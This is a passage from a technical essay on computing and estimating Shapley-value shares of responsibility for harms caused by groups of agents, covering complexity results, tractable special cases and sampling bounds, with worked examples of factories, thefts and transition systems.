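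This argument does not cover a designer who uses only one limit, but Yamazaki and Matsui (2025) give a hardness result for a single fixed limit in *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games*. In a bankruptcy game, creditors claim more than an estate contains, and a group's value is what is left of the estate after all the other creditors take their full claims. Yamazaki and Matsui show that this game is equivalent to one in which a group's value is the amount by which its total claims exceed a fixed level. The game therefore also describes a harm that grows by one unit for every unit released above a safe level.

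In this example, the factories release 8, 10, 12, 14 and 1 units, 45 in total. If the safe level is 22.5, half the total, each factory's share is half its own release. The same is true for any list of releases when the safe level is half their total, because a factory's marginal contributions in any order and in the reverse of that order add up to its release. If the safe level is 23 instead, the contributions of the factory releasing 1 unit still add up to 1 across an order and its reverse, unless the factories before it and the factories after it each release 22 units in total. In that case, its unit only brings the total up to the safe level in both orders, so it contributes nothing in either. Its share is therefore half a unit if the other four releases cannot be split into two groups with equal totals, and less than half a unit if they can. Here 8 + 14 = 10 + 12, so its share is 7/15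 of a unit.

Yamazaki and Matsui prove that deciding whether the share is below 1/2 is NP-complete in bankruptcy games where one claim is 1, all the others are even, and the estate is half the total claims, rounded down. Their proof relies on the NP-completeness of deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. They also report an earlier proof by Haris Aziz that computing the exact share in bankruptcy games is #P-complete. So the difficulty remains when the harm is gradual instead of sudden. They show that a share of a gradual harm is a sum of threshold shares, one for each unit of the harm.

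The comparison with 1/2 is hard only because it must be exactly right. With 50 other factories and a single even split into 25 and 25, the share falls short of 1/2 by the same 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ as before. A planner that could tolerate an error of one in a million near the limit would have no need to look for the split. (Accepting a *proportional* error helps less, because any such estimate must still distinguish a tiny share from zero.)

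### Harms without amounts

Shares can be hard to compute even when nobody contributes an amount. Standke and colleagues prove this for a "positive CNF game", in which a harm occurs only if every one of several safeguards fails, and any agent on a safeguard's list can defeat it. One of their examples can be recast as a warehouse theft. Employees 1, 2 and 4 can switch off the alarm, 1 and 3 can open the gate, and 2, 3 and 4 can turn the camera away. Any two employees can carry out the theft except 2 and 4, because neither can open the gate. Employees 1 and 3 each have a share of 1/3, and 2 and 4 each have a share of 1/6.

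It is easy to check whether an employee's share is above zero. His share is positive provided that he is on the list for some safeguard and that this list does not contain all of another, shorter list. Once everyone not on his list has joined, every other safeguard is down, and he can defeat the last one. For the exact share, Standke and colleagues add a manager who can defeat every safeguard alone. The manager is pivotal whenever those ahead of him have left at least one safeguard standing, so his share encodes the number of coalitions that fail. Adding more managers supplies the equations needed to recover that number by interpolation. The theorem covers arbitrary lists of safeguards, and rounding cannot make the computation easier because the lists contain no numerical quantities.

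The exact share is also hard to compute when a harm travels through a network. Suppose each agent controls a single one-way link between computers, and stolen files reach a buyer if the open links form a route to him. Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2024), in *Shapley Value Computation in Ontology-Mediated Query Answering*, prove that computing one agent's share in such a game is #P-hard. They study how much each fact in a database contributes to an answer, but their proof concerns a plain directed network in which every link is a player.

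The shares are still easy to compute in a four-link network. Suppose the files must cross link 1 and then either link 2 or links 3 and 4 in turn. The shares for links 1 to 4 are then 7/12, 1/4, 1/12 and 1/12. Bienvenu and colleagues obtain the same figures for a recipe database, where the links connect dishes to their ingredients. To turn a larger network into a counting problem, they add a new starting point with a direct link to the buyer and a chain of links to the old starting point. The owner of the direct link adds nothing only if every link in the chain is already open and the original links ahead of him connect the old starting point to the buyer. Subtracting his share from 1 gives a weighted count of the sets of links that form a connection, and varying the length of the chain gives the system of equations. It is easy to check whether one set of links connects two points, but Leslie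 Valiant showed in 1979 that counting the sets that do so is #P-hard.

In all these all-or-nothing cases, the share is short enough to write down. With 50 agents, it is a fraction whose denominator has at most 65 digits. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (Lyu and Peng, 2026) shows that this is not true of every game. The paper divides the credit for a prediction among the examples in a training set, where the prediction is a weighted average of the K examples most similar to the new case. When K equals the total number of examples, some exact Shapley values have denominators with exponentially many binary digits, so no algorithm can print them in polynomial time.

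This can happen because each coalition's prediction is an average, a fraction whose denominator is the coalition's total weight. If 20 examples have weights 1, 2, 4 and so on, their coalitions have more than a million different total weights, and adding fractions with that many different denominators can require an enormous common denominator. A harm that depends on an average, such as the concentration of a pollutant in mixed waste water, could raise the same problem.

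For squared error, the difficulty matters only when every digit is needed. Lyu and Peng give a deterministic method that computes the same values to within any chosen tolerance, in time that grows slowly as the tolerance shrinks. For absolute error, they prove that computing the exact value is #P-hard even when all the weights are equal. That theorem applies to whole-number targets written in binary and a K that grows as a power of the number of examples.

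### Would another measure be easier?

The Banzhaf index, an older alternative to the Shapley value in studies of voting, gives every coalition the same weight. An agent's index is the probability that it is pivotal if each of the other agents independently joins with probability 1/2. For the factory releasing 1 unit, this is 2/16 = 1/8. The index is no easier to compute exactly than the Shapley share. Multiplying it by the number of coalitions of the other agents gives the number in which the agent is pivotal, so the reduction needs neither padding nor interpolation. For example, the two look-alike lists give indices of 3/16 and 2/16, so the counts are 3 and 2. It is also no easier to tell whether the index is above zero, since it is zero exactly when the Shapley share is.

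Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility depends on the fewest other changes that would make the agent decisive, so computing it requires no counting. If all five factories release their chemicals, two of the larger four must hold back before the smallest can make the difference, so its degree is 1/3. Finding that minimum for a threshold harm is still hard, because the other factories still releasing chemicals must total exactly 11. But the answers to a few NP questions, such as "would holding back at most two others be enough?", would determine the minimum. A #P-hard problem, such as computing the Shapley share, is at least as hard as everything in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on top of NP, so on the usual assumptions the degree is easier to compute than the share.

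An employee's degree is very easy to compute for the warehouse theft. It is 1 divided by the length of the shortest list he is on, ignoring any list that includes everyone on a shorter list. This gives 1/2 for employees 1 and 3 and 1/3 for employees 2 and 4. A planner could compute such degrees for thousands of agents. But the four employees' degrees add up to 5/3, so they cannot serve as shares of one harm.

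### What the hardness results leave open

An agent may still be able to compute its exact share in some cases, because #P-hardness concerns the worst case as the number of agents grows. If the standard assumptions of complexity theory hold, no method can be both exact and fast for every harm of a given type. These theorems don't establish what proportion of real plans are hard, and their proofs use specially built cases, such as a list of releases in which each pair has its own decimal place.

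With ten agents, the exact share is easy to compute unless each coalition's value is itself slow to compute. Thirty agents form about a billion coalitions, which take 18 minutes to go through at a million per second. Fifty agents would take 36 years, but a threshold harm allows a much faster exact calculation. An agent can split the other 49 into groups of 24 and 25, which have about 17 million and 34 million subsets. It then lists each group's subsets by size and total, and matches the two lists to count the combinations that leave it pivotal. This takes a few billion simple steps, or about an hour at the same speed. The time still grows exponentially with the number of agents. With 100 agents, each half has about as many subsets as the full set of fifty had, so the calculation again takes decades.

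The difficulty also depends on how the harm is described, as it did for the game trees of Baier and colleagues. Given a table of all 2^n coalition values, the Shapley formula is fast relative to the size of the table, but nobody could store that table for 100 agents. The threshold results hold only when the releases have many digits. If the releases are small whole numbers, such as tonnes, dynamic programming computes the shares quickly. This method doesn't work for safeguards and networks in general, although particular arrangements of them may be simple.

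Real cases can be manageable even when the general problem has been proved hard. *Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* (Lupia, Mendicelli and colleagues, 2017) studies how to divide an Italian university's research score among its staff. Each researcher could be credited with up to two publications, each publication could be credited to only one of its authors, and a coalition's value was the best total score it could obtain. Computing shares in allocation games of this kind is #P-hard even when the goods have only two possible values. The university had thousands of researchers, far too many to apply the Shapley formula directly.

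Lupia and colleagues first simplified the problem and broke it into smaller pieces that could be solved separately without changing anyone's share. They then computed a lower and an upper bound on each researcher's share. For most researchers the two bounds were equal, which gave the exact share. For their largest case, Sapienza University of Rome, they also estimated the shares to within 5% with 99% probability in hours. Their success depended on who had written papers with whom, so the same approach may not work for a harm in which every agent's contribution interacts with every other's.

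## Harms whose shares can be computed quickly

Some harms are the sum of a few small interactions, and others depend only on how many agents of each kind take part. In both cases, a computer can find each agent's exact share without going through the coalitions one by one.

### Harms that add up from small rules

In *Marginal Contribution Nets*, Ieong and Shoham (2005) describe a situation with a list of rules. Each rule has a number, a set of agents who must be in the coalition and, in some cases, a set who must not be. A coalition's value is the sum of the numbers of the rules it satisfies.

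Suppose plant A releases a gas that does 2 units of harm. If plant B also releases a gas, the two gases react and do another 6 units, unless plant C releases a neutraliser. Two rules describe the total harm, "A: 2" and "A and B but not C: 6".

By additivity, an agent's share of the whole harm is the sum of its shares under the separate rules. Agents whom a rule does not mention have a share of 0 under it, so we can leave them out of the joining order. Take a rule with p required agents, q excluded agents and the number c. A required agent triggers the rule only by arriving after all the other required agents and before every excluded one, which happens in (p − 1)! q! of the (p + q)! orders. An excluded agent cancels the rule only if it arrives after all the required agents and before the other excluded ones, which happens in p! (q − 1)! orders. The shares are therefore

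$$\text{required agent: } c\,\frac{(p-1)!\,q!}{(p+q)!} \qquad\qquad \text{excluded agent: } -c\,\frac{p!\,(q-1)!}{(p+q)!}$$

For the 6-unit rule, p is 2 and q is 1, so A and B get 1 each and C gets −2. The other rule raises A's share to 3. The three shares sum to 2, the harm when all three plants go ahead. C's share is negative because its neutraliser reduces the harm. B's share is positive, even though the gases don't react when all three plants go ahead, because they would react if A and B went ahead without C.

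The running time is proportional to the length of the list. When every rule requires just two agents and excludes none, each agent's share is half the total value of the rules that mention it. Deng and Papadimitriou had already covered this pairwise case in 1994.

Ieong and Shoham prove that a list of rules can describe any harm, but the list may be as long as a full table of coalition values. Suppose a forest burns if at least one of n campers leaves a fire lit. If rules can't exclude campers, the list needs 2^n − 1 of them, which assign 1 to each camper, −1 to each pair to undo the double counting, and so on. Allowing exclusions reduces the list to n rules: "camper 1", "camper 2 but not camper 1", "camper 3 but neither 1 nor 2", and so on. With three campers, these rules give camper 1 a share of 1 − 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3, as symmetry requires.

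### Thresholds with small whole numbers

Threshold harms usually make for very long lists of rules, but there is another method if the amounts are small whole numbers. Dynamic programming builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones. Here, it counts the coalitions of each size and total, adding one agent at a time. Let c(k, t) be the number of coalitions with k members and total release t among the agents considered so far. A new agent that releases w either stays out or joins, so

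$$c_{\text{new}}(k,t) = c_{\text{old}}(k,t) + c_{\text{old}}(k-1,\,t-w)$$

In the river example, five factories release 4, 5, 6, 7 and 1 units, and the fish die if the total reaches 12. To find the share of the factory releasing 7, the computer adds the other four one at a time. The table lists the total for each coalition and leaves out totals of 12 or more, because the fish are already dead at those totals.

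| Factories considered | One member | Two members | Three members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | | |
| 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 9 | |
| 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 | 9, 10, 11 | |
| 4, 5, 6, 1 | 1, 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11 | 10, 11 |

The factory releasing 7 is pivotal when the total before it is from 5 to 11. The last row contains two such coalitions with one member, six with two and two with three. Each coalition of these sizes has weight 1/20, 1/30 and 1/20 respectively, so the share is 2/20 + 6/30 + 2/20 = 2/5. The same procedure gives 7/30 each to the factories releasing 5 and 6, and 1/15 each to those releasing 4 and 1. The factory releasing 4 has the same share as the one releasing 1 because each is pivotal for just two coalitions, both with two members.

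With only five factories, this saves no work over listing the coalitions. In larger problems, huge numbers of coalitions have the same size and total, and the computer stores only how many there are. With n agents and a threshold of T, computing one share takes about n²T steps. For 100 agents and a threshold of 1,000 tonnes, that is ten million steps, or ten seconds at a million steps per second. Each extra digit of precision in the releases makes the calculation ten times longer, so it takes almost three hours if they are recorded to the nearest kilogram and almost four months if they are recorded to the nearest gram.

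Rounding to a coarser unit shrinks the table but can greatly change the shares. Three factories releasing 4.4, 4.4 and 3.4 units pass a threshold of 12 only if all three take part, so each has a share of 1/3. After rounding to 4, 4 and 3, their total is only 11, which is below the threshold, so every share is 0.

### Agents of a few types

Two agents are of the same type if swapping one for the other never changes a coalition's value. The value then depends only on how many agents of each type the coalition contains.

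Three loaded lorries weighing 20 tonnes each and two empty ones weighing 10 tonnes each plan to cross a bridge that gives way at 50 tonnes. A coalition can contain zero to three loaded lorries and zero to two empty ones, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 values to compute instead of 32. A loaded lorry is pivotal if it joins one loaded and one empty lorry (four coalitions), one loaded and two empty lorries (two coalitions), or two loaded lorries and no empty ones (one coalition). Its share is 4/30 + 2/20 + 1/30 = 4/15. Each empty lorry has a share of 1/10.

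With 700 agents, 350 of each type, there are 351 × 351 = 123,201 values instead of 2^700, or about 5 × 10^210. If v(a, b) is the value of a coalition with a agents of type 1 and b of type 2, the share of a type 1 agent is

$$\sum_{a=0}^{349}\sum_{b=0}^{350}\binom{349}{a}\binom{350}{b}\,\frac{(a+b)!\,(699-a-b)!}{700!}\,\bigl(v(a+1,b)-v(a,b)\bigr)$$

The two binomial coefficients count the coalitions with that mix, and the fraction is the usual Shapley weight. Computing all the values takes about an eighth of a second at a million per second, or 34 hours if each needs a one-second simulation. Unlike the threshold method, this works however the harm depends on the two numbers. But the number of values grows quickly with the number of types. If the same 700 agents were split into seven types of 100, there would be about 10^14 values, which would take more than three years at a million per second.

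### Sparse networks and simple formulas

Even if every agent is different, the exact share may be easy to compute when each agent interacts with only a few others. Suppose four sheds with different owners stand in a row, and the row burns down if any two neighbouring sheds contain fireworks. A computer can work along the row and count the safe arrangements by how many sheds contain fireworks. Besides that number, it needs to track only whether the latest shed contains fireworks, because that determines whether the next one safely can.

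To find an owner's share, the computer counts the safe coalitions of the other owners, by size, and then counts how many stay safe when this owner joins. The difference at each size is the number of coalitions in which the owner is pivotal. Each owner at the end of the row has a share of 1/6, and each in the middle has 1/3. The same procedure could handle hundreds of sheds.

If the sheds stand in a square block instead, the computer must store a whole row at a time. With ten sheds to a row, there are up to 1,024 patterns to track, and with thirty, up to about a billion. The treewidth of a network is roughly the number of agents whose choices the computer must store at once. It is 1 for a single row and grows with the width of a block. Lupia and colleagues apply treewidth to allocation games, treating two agents as neighbours if they want the same item. If each agent gets at most one item,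 the shares can be computed in polynomial time for any fixed treewidth, but the time grows exponentially with the treewidth.

Shares can also be computed quickly for some harms with a simple logical structure. *A Tractable and Expressive Class of Marginal Contribution Nets and Its Applications* (Elkind, Goldberg and colleagues, 2008) studies "read-once" formulas, which join agents by "and" and "or" and mention each agent only once. Suppose a theft requires employee 1 or 2 to switch off the alarm and employee 3, 4 or 5 to open the gate. For each part of the formula, the paper's algorithm counts how many groups of each size succeed and how many fail. Because the parts have no employees in common, it can get the counts for the whole formula by multiplying the counts for its parts.

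Employee 1 is pivotal when he joins a group that lacks employee 2 and includes at least one of the other three. Three such groups have one member, three have two and one has three, so his share is 3/20 + 3/30 + 1/20 = 3/10. Employee 2 has the same share, and the other three have 2/15 each. If the theft had n steps, each with two people who could do it, the formula would mention only 2n people, but Elkind and colleagues prove that an equivalent list of Ieong and Shoham's rules would need at least 2^n rules if no rule had a negative number.

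They also apply the method to flows through series-parallel networks, which consist of smaller networks joined end to end or side by side. The four-link network in the stolen-files example is one. Its formula, "link 1, and either link 2 or both links 3 and 4", is read-once.

In the earlier warehouse example, each employee could defeat two of the three safeguards, so the formula was not read-once. But one can split it into cases with and without employee 1. With him, the theft needs any one of the other three employees. Without him, it needs employee 3 and either 2 or 4. The two cases are mutually exclusive, so their counts add. Among the groups formed from employees 2, 3 and 4, all three single employees and all three pairs succeed with employee 1, but only two of the pairs succeed without him. The group of all three succeeds either way. He is therefore pivotal for four groups, each with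 weight 1/12, and his share is 1/3, as before.

Such splitting produces a decomposable circuit, in which the parts joined by "and" never have an agent in common. The counting is quick if the parts joined by "or" either exclude each other or have no agents in common. A decision diagram splits the same way, one agent at a time, and *Efficient Computation of the Shapley Value for Game-Theoretic Network Centrality* (2014) lists it among the representations that allow polynomial-time calculation. However, the time is polynomial in the size of the finished diagram, and each split can double that size.

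### Optimism about everyone else

Changing the baseline can also make a share much easier to compute. The clearest results concern transition systems, which engineers use to check software. A transition system lists the states a system can be in and the possible steps between them. In this work, each state counts as a separate player that controls which step the system takes from it.

Suppose waste water flows past gates 1 and 2 into a river. The keeper of gate 1 could have diverted it into a side channel, where gate 3 leads either to a treatment plant or to the river. The keeper of gate 2 could have sent it straight to the plant. A group of keepers has value 1 if it could have kept the water out of the river and 0 if not, but whether it could have depends on what the other keepers do.

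| Version | Keepers outside the group | Keeper 1 | Keeper 2 | Keeper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | All do their worst | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Backward, pessimistic | 1 and 2 do what they actually did, 3 does his worst | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Backward, optimistic | 1 and 2 do what they actually did, 3 does his best | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the forward version, any two keepers can save the river, but none can do so alone. In the pessimistic version, keeper 2 can save it alone, but keeper 1 needs keeper 3. In the optimistic version, keepers 1 and 2 could each have saved it alone, since keeper 1 can rely on keeper 3. Backward versions start from a path the system actually took, so a planner would have to use the path it predicts for its plan instead.

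*Responsibility and verification* (Mascle, Baier and colleagues, 2021) introduced the forward version for transition systems. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) compares the difficulty of all three versions for four kinds of requirement. Under a safety requirement, the system must never enter a bad state. Under a reachability requirement, it must eventually enter a good state, and under a Büchi requirement, it must keep returning to good states forever. Under a parity requirement, every state has a number, and the highest number that recurs forever must be even.

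| Requirement | Forward: is the share above 0? | Forward: exact share | Pessimistic: is the share above 0? | Pessimistic: exact share | Optimistic: is the share above 0? | Optimistic: exact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | NP-complete | #P-complete | NP-complete | #P-complete | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Reachability | NP-complete | #P-complete | NP-complete | #P-complete | Polynomial | Polynomial |
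| Büchi | NP-complete | #P-complete | NP-complete | #P-complete | Polynomial | In #P |
| Parity | NP-complete | #P-complete | NP-complete | #P-complete | In NP | In #P |

(For the #P entries, the paper counts the coalitions in which a state is pivotal, without the Shapley weights.)

The optimistic share is easy to compute for reachability because no group needs more than one member. Suppose a group could have steered the system to a good state. Its route leaves the actual path for the last time at some state. The player at that state could have succeeded alone, because the system reached that state anyway and every later player cooperates. If there are m states where the player could have done this, each has a share of 1/m and every other state has 0. One path search per state finds them. Safety requirements work the same way.

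The pessimistic calculation assumes that everyone off the path works against the group, so the group's success may depend on a complicated combination of other states. To prove that this calculation is hard, Baier and colleagues add a new starting state with one exit to a dead end and another to the original system. If the actual path went to the dead end, it gives no information about how the original system would have behaved, so the pessimistic calculation becomes as hard as the forward one.

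Büchi requirements can be harder even under optimism, because the system may have to cross the actual path repeatedly, and several states may have to change together. Baier and colleagues give an example with n pairs of states in which any choice of one state from each pair is a smallest successful group. There are 2^n such groups, too many to list efficiently, but this does not prove that the shares are hard to compute. If those are the only smallest groups, each state's share is 1/(2n) by symmetry. Whether a polynomial-time method exists for every Büchi requirement remains open, as the "In #P" entry indicates.

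The optimistic share that is easy to compute gives a planner little information. A share limit of 0.1 permits any plan whose predicted path contains at least ten states that could each have prevented the harm alone, even if nobody in those states was likely to act.

### From states to agents

A person or program usually controls many states, and adding up the shares of those states can give the wrong share for whoever controls them. If one keeper looks after gates 1 and 3 and another looks after gate 2, the pessimistic shares of gates 1 and 3 add up to 1/3. But either keeper could have saved the river alone, so each keeper's share is 1/2.

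*Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, 2024) treats each group of states as a single player, or "actor". It groups states by the part of the program that acts next, the value of a variable, or the available actions. In its example of a car journey across Sweden, grouping by time of day shows that only the decisions at 8:00, 9:00, 10:00 and 13:00 affect whether the travellers arrive on time.

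Computing time grows exponentially with the number of actors but only linearly with the number of states. Baier and colleagues found this linear growth in tests with seven actors when they increased the number of states from 50,000 to 500,000. But a transition system, like a game tree, can be exponentially larger than its description. Thirty valves that are each open or closed take thirty lines to list but have more than a billion combined states.

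### Finding the few players who matter

Many systems have a huge number of states but only a few with a positive share. Adding or removing players with a share of 0 leaves the other shares unchanged, so a computer that can identify the few who matter needs to enumerate only their coalitions. The 2025 paper by Baier and colleagues gives a refinement algorithm for this:

1. Put all the states into one block, or a few blocks, and treat each block as a single player.
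2. Find the blocks that are pivotal for at least one coalition of blocks.
3. If any of these contains more than one state, split it and return to step 2.
4. Stop when every pivotal block is a single state.

Baier and colleagues prove that the remaining pivotal blocks are exactly the states with a positive share. In one worked example with 11 states, the algorithm isolates four, whose shares are 5/12, 5/12, 1/12 and 1/12. This reduces the number of coalitions to consider from 2,048 to 16.

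The speed depends on how the blocks are split. When a block turns a failing coalition into a successful one, some states become winning. The best splitting rules choose a state in the block that is at the edge of this newly won region, meaning that one step can lead out of it. For safety and reachability, at least one such state always has a positive share. Splitting off newly won states at random exceeded the one-minute time limit on all nine test models.

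These are some of the running times on a laptop, averaged over ten runs. The algorithm started from one block. A "player" is a single state, except in the medical laboratory, where it is a part of the program or an action that several parts perform together.

| Model | Players | Players with a positive share | Without refinement | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial test with one critical state | 332,999 | 1 | Over 60 s | 1.7 s |
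| Artificial Büchi test | 857,136 | 4 | Over 60 s | 3.0 s |
| Medical laboratory | 53 | 2 | Over 60 s | 23 s |
| Generals coordinating an attack | 38 | 20 | Over 60 s | 1.0 s |
| Railway station | 27 | 24 | 26 s | 7.7 s |
| Philosophers sharing forks | 22 | 22 | 0.73 s | 0.91 s |

The laboratory model has 1.7 million states, and its 53 players form about 9 × 10^15 coalitions. Refinement gave a share of 1/2 each to centrifuge 5 and the scheduler, which selects what acts next. The fault was a wrong comparison sign in the centrifuge's code, which could make the centrifuge stop a test early. Refinement cannot help when every player has a positive share, as with the philosophers, and even in favourable cases the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of players with a positive share. The tool also does not accept models that involve chance, so it could not compute shares for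 the snowy junction.

### When the harm lacks the structure

All these methods give exact shares of the modeled harm, but those shares are right only if the real harm has the assumed structure. Suppose three suppliers each provide a different chemical, and the chemicals are harmless in pairs but poisonous together. A list of pairwise rules would give each supplier a share of 0, though the true shares are 1/3. Two factories with equal releases may seem to be the same type, but if one is upstream of a town and the other is downstream, swapping them changes the harm.

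The way a programmer describes the order of decisions can change how responsibility is shared. Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann tested a model in which the scheduler chose a philosopher and a fork in a single step, and found that the scheduler had all the responsibility. When they rewrote the model so that each philosopher chose a fork first, the scheduler's share fell to 1/2. In a similar rewrite of a model of three generals, it fell from 1 to 0.08.

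The shares always add up to the modelled harm, so checking their sum would not catch these mistakes. A planner could simulate the full plan and compare the result with the modelled harm. That would expose the missing three-way reaction, but it tests only one of the 2^n coalition values, and the shares depend on all of them. Also simulating random smaller coalitions would test more of the model's structure, but could still miss a rare interaction.

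## Estimating the share by sampling

When a harm has none of these structures, an agent can still estimate its share. The share is an average over all joining orders, and a large random sample of orders has nearly the same average. Mann and Shapley sampled this way in 1960 to study voting in the US electoral college, as Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) note in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) credits Javier Castro, Daniel Gómez and Juan Tejada with proposing the method in 2009 for cooperative games in general.

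To estimate its own share, an agent repeats three steps:

1. Put all the agents in a random order.
2. Compute the value of the coalition ahead of it, and the value once it has joined.
3. Record the difference, which is its marginal contribution in that order.

The estimate is the average of the recorded differences. Take the factory releasing 7 units in the river example, where the fish die if the total reaches 12. If the factories releasing 5 and 1 come before it, it raises the total from 6 to 13, so the difference is 1. If only the factory releasing 4 comes before it, the total reaches only 11, so the difference is 0. The difference is also 0 if the factories releasing 5, 6 and 1 come first, because the total has already reached 12. Over many orders, the average approaches the true share of 2/5.

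### How many orders are enough

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray. If every draw lies between a and b, the average of m draws misses the true mean by ε or more with probability at most

$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2m\varepsilon^2}{(b-a)^2}\right)$$

Setting this equal to δ, the acceptable chance of a larger error, and solving for m gives the number of orders:

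$$m = \frac{(b-a)^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

If marginal contributions lie between 0 and 1, estimating the share to within 0.01 with 95% confidence requires ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400, sampled orders, regardless of the number of agents. Each order requires two coalition values, so at a million values per second the whole estimate takes about 0.04 seconds. Computing the value of every coalition of 50 agents at the same rate would take 36 years.

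The bound quadruples if b − a is 2 instead of 1. This happens if some contributions can be negative, as when an agent releases a neutraliser. It also happens if each coalition value comes from a single simulation that involves chance. Such a simulation returns 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it does not, so the difference between two results can be −1, 0 or 1.

| Additive error, with 95% confidence | Orders if coalition values are exact | Orders if each value is one noisy simulation |
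|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | 2,952 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 73,778 |
| 0.001 | 1.8 million | 7.4 million |

One noisy run per coalition is enough because the agent doesn't need an accurate value for any single coalition, which can take 10,000 runs. The noise averages out across the sampled orders, as does the error from sampling only some of the orders, so 147,556 runs are enough for an error of 0.01. At one second per run, that takes 41 hours for a single plan. Reusing the same random numbers in both runs of a pair (for example, the same patches of ice on the same road) can help. If the agent's joining never prevents the harm in any such pair, the difference is always 0 or 1 and the smaller bound applies again.

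Hoeffding's bound allows for the worst case, and most cases need fewer orders. If the harm is all-or-nothing and the true share is 0.1, a normal approximation suggests that about 3,500 orders would keep the error below 0.01. Castro and colleagues used this kind of approximation, which requires the variance of the contributions and is strictly valid only as the number of orders goes to infinity. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (Maleki and colleagues, 2013) gives bounds that hold for any finite number of orders.

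An investigator who wants everyone's share can use the same sampled orders for every agent. Mitchell and colleagues point out that walking through one order from the empty coalition to the full one takes n + 1 values and gives a marginal contribution for each agent. But more estimates mean more chances that one is badly wrong. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) handles this by adding up the separate chances of error. To keep the total at 0.05 for 100 agents, each estimate may miss with a probability of only 0.05/100, which raises the number of orders from 18,400 to about 41,500. A planner estimating only its own share still needs just the 18,400.

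### Bias from an optimised baseline

Noise averages out only if it is as large in one direction as in the other. Under Mu and Najib's baseline, computing the share requires finding the outsiders' least harmful response. If an agent simulates each possible response a few times and takes the lowest result, its estimate of that harm will tend to be too low, because the lowest result often comes from a response that did less harm in those few runs than it would on average.

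Suppose a harm happens with probability 1/2 whatever anyone does, so the agent's true share is 0. The agent has ten alternatives to its plan, the other agents have none, and the computer runs each alternative 100 times. Each of the ten results has a standard error of 0.05, and the lowest of them averages about 0.42. When the agent joins the coalition, it follows its plan and there is nothing left to minimise, so the result averages 0.5. Each joining order therefore overstates the agent's share by about 0.08 on average. Sampling a million orders would make the estimate very precise, but it would still be about 0.08 instead of 0.

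The estimate can also be too low. Suppose an agent plans to open a sluice. If it does, a field floods with probability 1/2 whatever the agent's neighbour does, and if the sluice stays shut, the field stays dry. The agent's true share is 1/2. If the neighbour is the one with ten alternatives, the value of the agent alone comes out at 0.42 and the estimated share settles at about 0.46.

A poor search causes a different bias. If it misses the outsiders' best response to a coalition, it overestimates the harm for that coalition. The full coalition has no outsiders, so its value is unaffected, but the empty coalition's value may be much too high. The shares add up to the full coalition's value minus the empty coalition's, so the agents' total responsibility comes out too small. A planner with a weak model of how others could have avoided a harm will therefore tend to underestimate their responsibility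 and its own.

More runs per coalition value reduce the bias from luck. In the two examples above, four times as many runs would halve it. The agent can also choose the alternative that looks safest in one batch of runs and estimate its harm from a fresh batch. That estimate is never too low on average, because the chosen alternative can't be safer than the safest one. The true value therefore lies, on average, between the one-batch and two-batch estimates, and a wide gap between them is a sign that the share is unreliable.

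### Small shares of large harms

An additive error of 0.01 is adequate for a share limit of 0.1. If the agent accepts only plans with an estimate of 0.09 or less, a plan over the limit has at most a one-in-twenty chance of being accepted. But for a harm that would kill a million people, the same error amounts to 10,000 deaths.

Suppose the agent's true share of that harm is 0.00001, so that it is pivotal in one of every 100,000 orders. A sample of 18,400 random orders would include none of these with probability (1 − 0.00001)^18,400, or about 0.83. In 83% of runs, the agent would report a share of exactly zero, although its responsibility amounts to ten deaths. In the other 17%, the estimate would be at least 1/18,400, more than five times too large.

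Whether this matters depends on the rule. A limit of 0.1 permits both a share of 0.00001 and a share of zero. But a designer might reasonably set the limit in deaths, or have the agent weigh its share of the harm against a benefit, and then the difference between ten deaths and none could change the decision. The agent should at least not treat an estimate of zero as proof that it has no share. For an all-or-nothing harm, if the agent is pivotal in none of 18,400 sampled orders, it can rule out only shares above 0.00016, with 95% confidence.

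A multiplicative guarantee would solve the problem by keeping the error to, say, 10% of the true share. For a share of 0.00001, that requires sampling about 38 million orders, which would take two and a half years at one second per coalition value. The agent also doesn't know the share in advance, so it can't tell when it has sampled enough. Lupia and colleagues avoid this second problem in their university case by substituting a known positive lower bound for the unknown share. The method requires more samples when that bound is smaller.

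No fast method is likely to estimate an agent's share within a constant factor for every harm. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, explain why with two cases. In the first, no coalition causes the harm, so every share is 0. In the second, exactly one coalition causes it, and its members have positive shares. An estimate within any constant factor of the truth must be 0 in the first case and positive in the second, so it would reveal whether the harmful coalition exists. If an algorithm can only query coalition values one at a time, it may have to check all 2^n coalitions to find this out. If it has the rule that produces the values, written as a logical circuit, it must determine whether any input makes the circuit output 1, which is an NP-complete problem.

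Thresholds cause the same difficulty as the arguably strange case of a harm that a single exact coalition causes and anyone else prevents by joining in. Deciding whether a factory's share is above zero is NP-complete, and an estimate within a constant factor would settle it. The argument does not apply where positive shares are easy to recognise, as in the warehouse theft.

### Getting more from each sample

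An agent is equally likely to arrive in any position, so it is equally likely to have any number of predecessors, from none to all the other agents. Its share is therefore the average of its mean contributions to groups of each size. Maleki and colleagues proposed stratified sampling for Shapley values, which estimates the mean for each size separately instead of leaving the mix of sizes to chance.

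The 100 fishermen are an ideal case for sampling by group size. A fisherman is pivotal only when he comes tenth, so one sample for each size gives his exact share. Plain sampling with 18,400 orders would still have a standard error of 0.0007.

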